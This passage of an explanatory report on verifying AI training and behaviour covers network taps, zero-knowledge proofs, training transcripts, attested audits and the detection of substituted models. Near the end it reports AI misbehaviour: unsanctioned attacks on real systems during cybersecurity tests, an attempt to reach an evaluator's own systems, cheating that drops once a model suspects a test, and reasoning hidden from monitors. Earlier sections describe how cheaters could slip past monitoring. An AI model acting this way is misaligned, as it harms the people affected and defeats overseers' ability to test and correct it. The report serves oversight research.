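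Disks are much slower to wipe. One advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 when Amodo Design filled it completely. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take more than 24 hours. If sending a full update takes about a day, wipes have to happen at least daily to be useful, and a 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work. Amodo Design plans to try writing to several disks at once and to study data centres that keep the disks away from the accelerators.

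### Proofs in place of a sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs could let the prover answer the verifier's challenges while keeping the verifier's equipment away from its data. Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they take less computation. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip could process those tokens in under a second.

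Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computing required. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips can produce nearly 11,000. If all of those passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. In Cankaya's example, the 100 chips are 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result, if proving time keeps growing with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

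A small test in July 2026 was less encouraging, as proving that a tiny model had produced one token took over a million times as long as running the model. Unlike zkLLM, this test reproduced the chip's rounding exactly. A version using whole-number arithmetic was about ten times faster but sometimes allowed a token the original model would not have chosen.

If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, setting aside 0.1% of a data centre's computing would be enough to prove one token in a billion. A cheater could expect to falsify about a billion tokens before being caught. The person who ran the test first estimated that this would let a few gigabytes of hidden data leave a rack, and concluded that this much checking was enough. A later correction raised the estimate to tens of terabytes, because each step produces intermediate results as well as a token, and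 the cheater could hide data in both.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. At one byte per weight, tens of terabytes would carry only a few dozen full updates for a trillion-weight model, far fewer than ordinary training needs. But the same amount could carry many copies of a finished model. The corrected figure therefore supports using sparse checking to prevent training, but not to keep a secret model from leaving the rack.

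The proofs have other limitations. Most systems require the prover to reveal the model's structure, such as the number of layers, though not its weights. How to reproduce a large model's rounding inside a proof is also unsolved. Programming mistakes in other zero-knowledge systems have let false statements pass, so the verifier would have to examine the proof software carefully.

### Hardware built to give guarantees

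*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would put the monitoring next to the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A *guarantee processor* monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* around the equipment shows whether anyone has opened it. In the strongest design it describes, all data going to or from the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor could add up the operations in a training run that used many chips.

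Unlike taps and reruns, FlexHEG could stop a forbidden computation before it happens. The guarantee processor could refuse to let the accelerator continue, and the enclosure could permanently disable the chip if someone tried to break in. The parties could also agree to change the rules later through a software update. But both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and letting outsiders audit it, which would leave the earlier problem of showing that a factory followed the design.

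The FlexHEG proposal aimed to have the technology ready by 2027, in time for the largest data centres under construction. Building it into the accelerators would take much longer. The proposal estimates one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If it started in December 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

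A version added to existing chips would be quicker, perhaps replacing the part that connects each accelerator to the network, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the accelerator. Taps and splitters look like the better choice for an agreement in the next few years, and FlexHEG could be added later.

### What exists so far

Engineers have built something similar to most of the parts, usually for a different purpose or on a much smaller scale:

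| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 at Frankfurt's stock exchange | A version whose outputs rival states can both check |
| Removal of hidden messages from traffic | A high-speed prototype from Rice University on a programmable switch | A fixed-function version that can resist sabotage by a state |
| Sealed checking room | Systems that examine nuclear warheads and reveal only a pass or a fail | A version for AI models, with power and inputs that both sides trust |
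| Exact reruns | An emulator tested on a model with 4 billion weights | Greater speed, and tests on frontier models |
| Memory checks | Wipes on small devices and single servers | A test that reply times can distinguish one server's memory from another's |
| Shielding | Secure rooms for government secrets | Shielding cheap enough for a whole data centre |

No test of the complete system appears to have been published by December 2026. *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates some of Plan A's checks, reports that Amodo Design divided the engineering work for the plan's taps and reruns into 17 tasks. Amodo graded only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. In the program's demonstration, a device hides one training step among ordinary inference. Each check has about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten checks have a combined chance of more than 99.7%. But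 the data are simulated, and at least six of the 17 tasks involve physical equipment that no program can test.

More people are entering the field, which should help. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss proofs, reruns, sensors and protected hardware.

Critics doubt that the methods would withstand a determined state. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably work around the existing prototypes, but that more aggressive measures might gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a cheater could set millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. Claude Mythos's discoveries make this a serious concern. A state could also build a copy of the equipment and practise on it in secret.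 The layered design helps because an attack has to defeat every layer at once, but only red teams with strong AI systems of their own can measure how much it helps.

Forethought also argues that detecting a violation after several days might be too late if AI progress is very fast. This objection applies to Cankaya's system, which checks samples after the event. The verifier could send challenges every hour, but it would then need more checking capacity and a faster way to settle disputes. Limits on data speed slow a secret training run from the start, which is a good reason to combine them with taps, even if clever training methods weaken the limits.

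Most of this work concerns inference, where a small group of accelerators can answer a request on its own and the tap handles little more than text. In a training run, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange large blocks of numbers. Cankaya would either put the whole training cluster behind one set of taps or tap its internal networks as well. Amodo Design is still investigating whether passive splitters work reliably at those networks' speeds.

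## Can a record prove how a model was trained?

The weights of a finished model don't show how much computing produced them, what data the developer used or whether it followed its stated methods. Repeating the whole training doesn't settle these questions because, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*, two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different weights. A verifier therefore has no single correct result to compare the model with. Tests of the finished model can also miss tampering. Su and colleagues altered a model's training in a way that changed selected answers but barely changed its overall benchmark scores.

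A developer can offer better evidence by keeping a *training transcript*, a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of the run.

### Repeating part of a run

In the basic method, which Su and colleagues use for outsourced training, the developer commits to its inputs and checkpoints, and the verifier then reruns randomly chosen intervals. The inputs include the random seeds, which determine the order of the data and every other random choice. Each checkpoint must include the weights and the state of the *optimiser*, the part of the program that decides how far to adjust each weight.

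Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000, which makes ten checkpoints and ten intervals:

1. The developer commits to the starting weights, code, data, seeds and all ten checkpoints.
2. The verifier draws two intervals at random, say the fourth and the ninth.
3. The developer hands over checkpoints 3, 4, 8 and 9 with the data used between them, and the verifier checks all of this against the commitments.
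4. The verifier trains for 1,000 steps from checkpoint 3 and compares the result with checkpoint 4, then does the same from checkpoint 8 to checkpoint 9.

If the developer secretly used other data in three of the ten intervals, both draws miss those intervals with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%, so the verifier catches the developer 53% of the time. If the developer tampered with only one interval, the chance of catching it is 20%.

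These two checks repeat a fifth of the training. For a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. Shorter intervals reduce this computation. If a run were divided into 1,000 intervals and 30% of them had been tampered with, nine checks would have about a 96% chance of catching it and would repeat less than 1% of the run. But the developer would have to keep 1,000 checkpoints, and for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the weights in each one take up about 810 gigabytes.

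The verifier also needs to check the first and last checkpoints in the chain. The last checkpoint must match the model that the developer submitted, or a valid transcript could belong to a different model. At the other end, a developer could train in secret first and present the resulting weights as the starting point. For a model trained from scratch, the verifier can prevent this by requiring that the starting weights be generated from an agreed seed.

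*Proof-of-learning* (2021) established this approach of logging checkpoints and rerunning part of the log. *Proof-of-training-data* (2023) added a statistical test that looks for traces of recent data in each checkpoint, since a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. Researchers later showed that forged transcripts could pass some of these checks and take less computation than honest training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also found that the statistical test did not reliably detect undeclared data added to the declared data.

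### Telling rounding errors from cheating

Training on a different type of chip gives slightly different weights because of rounding, which also affects inference. A verifier can accept small differences, but a dishonest developer may then try to hide its changes within the tolerance.

Su and colleagues set the tolerance by experiment. They run a short stretch of the declared training on several types of chip, record how far the *gradients* (the numbers the optimiser uses to adjust each weight) differ, and triple the largest differences. They calibrated on ten types of Nvidia and AMD chip, and their tests included fine-tuning (further training) of a finished model with 4 billion weights. The method caught every attempt to skip data, reuse old gradients, calculate at lower precision or alter the data. It also defeated an attacker who knew the tolerances and tried to stay within them. Checking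 added 14.3% to the computation.

A limit set for one training job doesn't always suit another. A limit calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals in a run that trained on general instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues show that a forged record can pass when the tolerance is too loose. They trained very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and simulated a cheat who stopped training early and invented the rest of the record. The verifier drew ten segments of 50 steps each and reran them. In one case, the cheat had stopped 35 steps into one of these segments. Because those 35 steps were genuine, the error stayed within the tolerance and the forgery passed.

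Their reruns mostly caught forgeries about as often as the formula for random checks predicts. When the cheat had invented 10% of the run, 31–47% of forgeries passed the full set of checks. At 30%, only 2–4% passed, and at 50% none did. Catching 95% of forgeries at the 10% level would require rerunning 29 segments.

SciCheck also includes a statistical judge, which compares summaries of the submitted gradients with those from a run by the verifier. It detected some kinds of tampering, but neither it nor the other statistical detectors tested did much better than chance on invented runs that copied genuine statistics. The judge requires the verifier to train a full reference model, which brings the total cost to 1.5–2.3 times that of retraining. That is too expensive for a frontier model, and the reruns alone did about as well as the complete system.

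After each pass through the data, the SciCheck design draws segments to check, so that the developer can delete the others to save storage. But once all ten draws have appeared, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. A real audit would have to avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment an independent chance of selection, so that the developer cannot infer anything about later draws from earlier ones.

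### Checking steps as they happen

Training Witnesses works this way and moves most of the cost from the verifier to the developer. A recording program on the developer's machines does the following at each training step:

- It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state and a hash of the data.
- It lets the step run and records the new weights and state in the same way.
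- It derives a random number from the record so far, and in 1% of cases repeats the step and compares the results.

The program signs each entry and links it to the one before. The verifier reads the chain and checks the final model against it, without doing any training. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, a single false step has a 1% chance of discovery, but the chance of discovering at least one of 300 false steps is 95%. In tests on language models, Liu and Sharma found that detection rates closely matched the theory. Detection was almost certain when the amount of altered data was large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research.

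Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the fingerprint combines the weights along fixed random directions. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once. Liu and Sharma tried to make such a change in a model with 100 million weights, but could not make a meaningful one without damaging the model's normal behaviour. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker for these changes, because if the optimiser's state is also correct, the only remaining check on a repeated step compares one randomly chosen weight.

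A bigger weakness is that the recorder runs on a computer the developer controls. Its code is scrambled to protect the signing keys, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't extract or alter it. They gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false transcript, and it failed, but they did not commission a full professional security audit. That test may be enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have built. However, a frontier company could spend months trying to forge a transcript, and a state could spend years. The design also treats an abandoned run as a failure, to stop developers restarting until they get lucky. A frontier version would therefore need a rule for runs that crash.

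### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a recorder or show anyone the weights, but proving every training step takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

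*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only a sample of the training computation. During training, the chips would hash selected intermediate results from every layer of the model. When an auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen results followed from the committed inputs. One matrix multiplication can have more than 30 million results, but the developer would need to prove only 4,605 of them. If 1% of the results were wrong, the chance that the sample contained none of the wrong ones would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

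The developer makes all these commitments, so it could invent a consistent record of computation that never took place. The design therefore also needs network taps, whose fingerprints must match the committed results, but the taps cannot capture traffic between chips in the same server.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that recording would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, while a challenge to a single operation would cost about $12. They suggest a mix of challenges costing $326,000 in total for a $100 million run.

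Checking only the amount of computing would cost even less, at $15,000–25,000. A developer that secretly trained on ten times its declared data would have to use undeclared data in nine out of ten training steps, and checking two steps at random would catch this 99% of the time. If it used only 10% more data than declared, a 99% chance of catching it would require checking 49 steps.

Most of these figures are estimates. They did measure how much training slows when it is made exactly repeatable, which was 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. They list 13 unsolved problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving *backpropagation*, the calculation that produces the gradients, in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody had done this for a full language model, and if it proves impossible, they would have to redesign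 the method.

The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say all three are becoming more important at the frontier. Chips also occasionally flip a bit by accident, and an exact check can't distinguish even one such error from tampering. The researchers expect roughly 100 to 1,000 of these errors in a run of this size.

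Liang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by proving a finished model's test score rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then picks test data, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. But a model trained on forbidden data, or with ten times the declared amount of computing, could pass the same test. In April, Ansari ranked cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware-level mechanisms, and the newer work doesn't overturn that judgement.

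The next table compares the largest tests with a model of a trillion weights:

| Work | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Times smaller than a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | 2 million |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights on two GPUs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 500 |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion weights, fine-tuning only | 14.3% more computation | 250 |
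| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 7 billion weights, repeatability only | 1.6–8.2% more time | 140 |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights, proof of a score only | 131 seconds for the main operations | 77 |

The gap in compute is far wider than the gap in model size. Liu and Sharma timed their system over 100 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for their largest model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 80 million times as much compute.

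### What protected hardware can attest

Trusted execution environments could protect the recorder better than scrambled code does. The developer would run an approved recording program inside this protected hardware, and an attestation would show that nobody had replaced the program.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes attestation as a check on the identity and security of the protected environment before any sensitive code or data enters it. A verifier can learn that the chips are genuine, that their protection is switched on and, with a suitable setup, which software they loaded. The verifier doesn't learn what data the software then read or how many steps it performed, unless the software also records this. Attestation can therefore make a transcript more trustworthy but can't replace it.

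The protected area has grown, but it is still much smaller than a large training cluster. On H100 and H200 systems, NVIDIA offers a mode that covers eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them, but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer B200 and B300 systems encrypt those links, also for up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72, which according to VentureBeat was the first platform to protect a whole rack, covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. NVIDIA says its protection preserves up to 98% of normal performance, so speed is no longer the main obstacle. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 of these racks.

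To attest a cluster, a verifier needs a signed report from each chip and evidence that the reports come from the parts actually wired together in the machine. Otherwise, an operator could forward the verifier's requests to an approved chip elsewhere while a modified one did the work. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed such relay and substitution attacks among the open problems, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards. For a training run, the verifier would also need evidence that the attested racks worked on the same job, which requires linking their attestations to the transcript.

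NVIDIA designed its Confidential Bare Metal product to let an AI laboratory keep its model secret from the company that owns the data centre. The laboratory operates and verifies the protected environment itself. In an audit, the laboratory is the party under suspicion, so an outside verifier would have to choose or approve the recording software, check the attestations independently and prevent physical tampering. Su and colleagues note that researchers have recently found weaknesses in protected AI systems, both inside the processors and in the machines that host them.

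### Runs that leave no transcript

A complete transcript can support some claims that something did not happen during its run. Training Witnesses hashes every overlapping passage of a fixed length in the training data, so a verifier can check that the questions from a particular test are not there. The hashes match only exact wording, so they would miss a paraphrase. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer promise in advance that a run would use no reinforcement learning, or would stay below a certain number of operations. Each proof would then check the promise and update a running total of operations.

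A transcript of one training run cannot show that there were no others. SciCheck deliberately omits exploratory runs, because researchers seldom know the right settings until they have tried several. A frontier developer could likewise train five models and publish a valid transcript of one. If it trained the declared model on a secret model's answers, the transcript's computing total would also omit the computation needed to produce those answers.

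Transcripts can still help a verifier account for a cluster's time, because the verifier can use reruns to estimate how long each step should take. Suppose a developer reports 100,000 steps of 12 seconds each on 100,000 accelerators, but the verifier estimates from reruns that nine seconds would have been enough. The extra time comes to 300,000 seconds, in which the cluster could have performed another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A slow network might explain the difference, so the verifier would need power readings or network records to find out what the chips were doing. If the developer did its other training on a separate cluster, the timings would not reveal it.

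## What evidence can support claims about a model's behaviour?

A training transcript can show how a developer made a model, but not how the model will behave. For that, developers and auditors rely mostly on tests. A claim such as "this model passed the safety test" contains at least five smaller claims, and each needs its own record:

| Question | Record that helps to answer it | How the claim could still mislead |
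|---|---|---|
| Which model took the test? | Hash of the weights | The developer tested a smaller or earlier version |
| With which tools and settings? | Signed list of instructions, tools, filters and sampling settings | The released product has more tools or weaker filters |
| Which test did it take? | Hashes of the questions and the scoring program | The developer had trained the model on the questions |
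| What was the result? | Signed score, with transcripts of every attempt | The developer reported only the best attempt |
| Is this the model now in use? | Attestation with each answer, or checks on a sample of answers | The developer changed the model after the test |

A model's settings are easy to overlook. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A hash of the weights would be the same for both, so a customer could not use it to determine which safeguards were on during a test.

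Testers may also switch safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This is serious evidence about the model, but it doesn't measure how often customers would see such behaviour with the safeguards on.

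### Testing inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use trusted execution environments to connect a test result to the answers that users later receive. Their method has three steps:

1. *Preparation.* If the model is too big for the protected hardware, the developer makes a smaller version there by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. The hardware attests that this version came from the original.
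2. *Audit.* The hardware runs the auditor's secret questions on the developer's secret model, as in the earlier example, and releases one overall result. Its attestation includes hashes of the model, questions and scoring program, and goes into a *transparency log*, an append-only public list built so that outsiders can detect any removed or changed entry.
3. *Use.* When a user sends a prompt, the protected hardware checks that it has loaded the audited model and stops if the hashes differ. The user gets the answer with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

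Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using Amazon's protected processors and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. A test that generated a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a general-purpose processor instead of a GPU. The researchers expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, and NVIDIA's figures for its newer hardware suggest it could now be much smaller.

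The preparation step is a weak point because the attestation shows that the quantised model came from the full-precision model, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the quantised model scored 51.4% in the protected hardware, while the full-precision model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Their rates of toxic answers were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A company that tests the quantised model and serves the full-precision one would need separate evidence for each property it makes claims about.

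Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party could rely on the attestation it trusted most. But then a flaw in any of the systems could leak the weights or the questions.

### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof of a test score, as in the design by Liang and colleagues, doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty. The proving time depends on how many times the test runs the model. A multiple-choice question may need only one pass. At zkLLM's 803 seconds per pass, proving the answers to 1,000 such questions would take one chip about nine days, or 100 chips a little over two hours. Written answers can take far longer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a general-purpose proof system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. If it proved each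 token separately, one 200-token answer would take about six days.

The developer also has to see the questions to compute the answers, so the auditor can't keep the questions secret for the next test, as it could with protected hardware. And the proof needs an exact scoring rule. It is easy to check whether a model chose option B, but much harder to write a formula for whether an essay would help someone build a weapon. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that the properties most relevant to trusting AI agents are too open-ended to encode easily in such proofs. A second model could act as judge inside the proof, but this would require more computation and the judge could be wrong.

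### Checking the answers customers receive

The company serving a model may not run it as advertised, sometimes by accident. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some companies' versions matched only 61–72% of a reference version's behaviour in using tools. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it.

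The obvious way to check whether a particular model produced an answer is to rerun the request, but rounding can change the answer even when the model is the same. In one experiment, running the same prompt 1,000 times on the same software produced 80 different answers, even with random sampling switched off. DiFR ("divergence from reference") is a way to tolerate these differences without accepting answers from a different model.

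A language model gives each possible next token a score. In a common method of sampling, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a starting number called the seed. A verifier with the weights, prompt, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the software should have picked. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's result exactly.

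When the provider returns a different token from the one the verifier's copy of the model prefers, the verifier measures the gap between the two tokens' total scores. Suppose the provider returned "large" and the verifier's copy prefers "big". A gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, whereas a gap of 3 suggests another model or other settings. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on approved hardware. It can process a whole answer at once, which is faster than generating the answer token by token.

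Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and judged their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Departure from the agreed settings | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 (8-billion-weight models) | 100–500 |
| Wrong seed (8-billion-weight models) | 100–500 |
| Less precise storage of the model's working memory (8-billion-weight models) | 1,000–5,000 |
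| Slightly more random sampling (30-billion-weight model, several types of chip) | Not reliably detected by the standard score |

The last change became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the provider and verifier used the same chips and software. Other ways of combining the gaps also helped.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier that checked 1,000 honest batches would wrongly flag about ten. Checking more tokens will resolve some of these false alarms, but not those that arise because an honest provider's software consistently differs from the reference. One widely used program differed from the reference about as much as a model with less precise working memory, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on which chips and programs are acceptable.

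A second version of DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But it shows only that the stated model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a different model, run the stated model over the text, and submit genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions when the stakes are high.

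Customers of a closed model can't run either version of the check, because both require the weights. An auditor could run it in a protected facility like the sealed room described earlier. The exact reruns that Cankaya demonstrated in 2026 would remove the need for a tolerance if the prover logs how its chips did the arithmetic.

The main experiments didn't include a model with altered safety training. Such a model might behave differently from the original only on dangerous requests, and averaging over ordinary traffic could easily hide the difference. A verifier would need to include rare and dangerous requests in its sample.

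### Authentic records of misleading tests

Even when all these methods work, the verifier can still be misled if the test itself is poor. UK AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. One model taking the test tried to cheat, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. A signed failing score from that test would have been authentic, but it would not have shown whether the model could solve the intended problem.

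A good test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This leaves little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 cases and sees no bad behaviour. By the earlier formula for clean random checks, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour in such cases is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are relevant, and the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is below about 7%.

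The 96% figure doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse if it had suspected nothing. The model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and it may also suspect tests during real work. Evaluators need to know how often this happens in real work, and how the model's behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test.

Anthropic reports that it used readings of the model's internal state to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Claude Opus 5.5 (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

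*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an incentive to cheat on a task. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and it covers only one artificial task, but it shows how a low cheating rate in a test could result from the model detecting that it is being tested.

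The same uncertainty affects how to interpret UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have been more aware of being evaluated.

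Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test therefore deserves more weight than a pass when the model suspects it is being tested.

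### Can tests show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some safety claims can't be verified by any behavioural test. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't start to escape human control. But tests record only what a model does, and a model that hides a bad objective during testing can produce the same record as a model without one, so the record can't distinguish them.

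Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would fail a test half the time, and a model without one would always pass, a pass lowers the probability to about 5%. If a model with a hidden objective would recognise the test and always pass, a pass leaves the probability at 10%, however carefully the auditor signs and stores the result.

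Seth and Sankarapu don't reject testing in general. They accept behavioural evidence for showing that a model has a certain ability, or for setting limits on bias. For hidden objectives and deception, they want evidence from inside the model as well. Their proposed pilot combines three kinds:

- a *linear probe*, a simple detector trained to recognise a property from the model's internal activity;
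- *activation patching*, which changes parts of that activity to see which ones cause the behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An outside verifier would reproduce all three inside protected hardware, using thresholds an independent party had set beforehand, and would publish the outcome even if the reproduction failed.

Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Such probes could still produce many false alarms to investigate. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of the deceptive answers would flag about 950 of them in a million answers, along with nearly 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set of methods is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion. They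 also concede that current methods for interpreting models are not mature enough to close the gap alone.

Regulators usually need to know whether a model's risk is low enough, not to have proof that it lacks any dangerous ability or tendency. A developer can support the claim that the risk is low enough by combining tests with monitoring and limits on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. A developer doesn't have to prove that a model is well aligned if those safeguards would work even against a hostile one.

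Seth and Sankarapu answer that controls limit risk only while they hold, and that some laws concern the model itself. This is a good reason to write narrower claims into law, but the reply they are answering still seems right about how to manage risk. Its weakness is that the same model may evade both the tests and the controls. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded, partly from 25 interviews with experts, that existing oversight largely worked but depended on properties that might not last. The experts disagreed about how much to trust tests that tempt models to misbehave.

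Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Evaluators could investigate this by testing models with deliberately planted objectives, although these may be easier to find than objectives that arose by themselves.

### Records of real use

Records of real use can show behaviour that tests missed. Real use also matters because a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or letting it use more computing power for each answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways of governing models while they run and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself.

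A log's contents determine what an investigator can learn from it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that each record of an agent's action include the original request, the agent's permissions, the relevant policy, the tool it used, the data it touched and the time, along with any checks or requests for human help.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) proposes that a record is adequate for a yes-or-no finding only if its contents determine the answer. For example, if a log shows when an agent opened a customer's file but not when the agent's permission expired, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the agent still had permission. This test does not cover fairness and robustness because they concern patterns across many cases rather than particular events.

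Even complete logs are useful only if someone can find the important entries. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The episode shows the value of keeping transcripts and of having an outsider ask for them.

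Monitoring can also stop an agent before it does harm, but monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. A log of a model's written reasoning may therefore leave out much of its reasoning.

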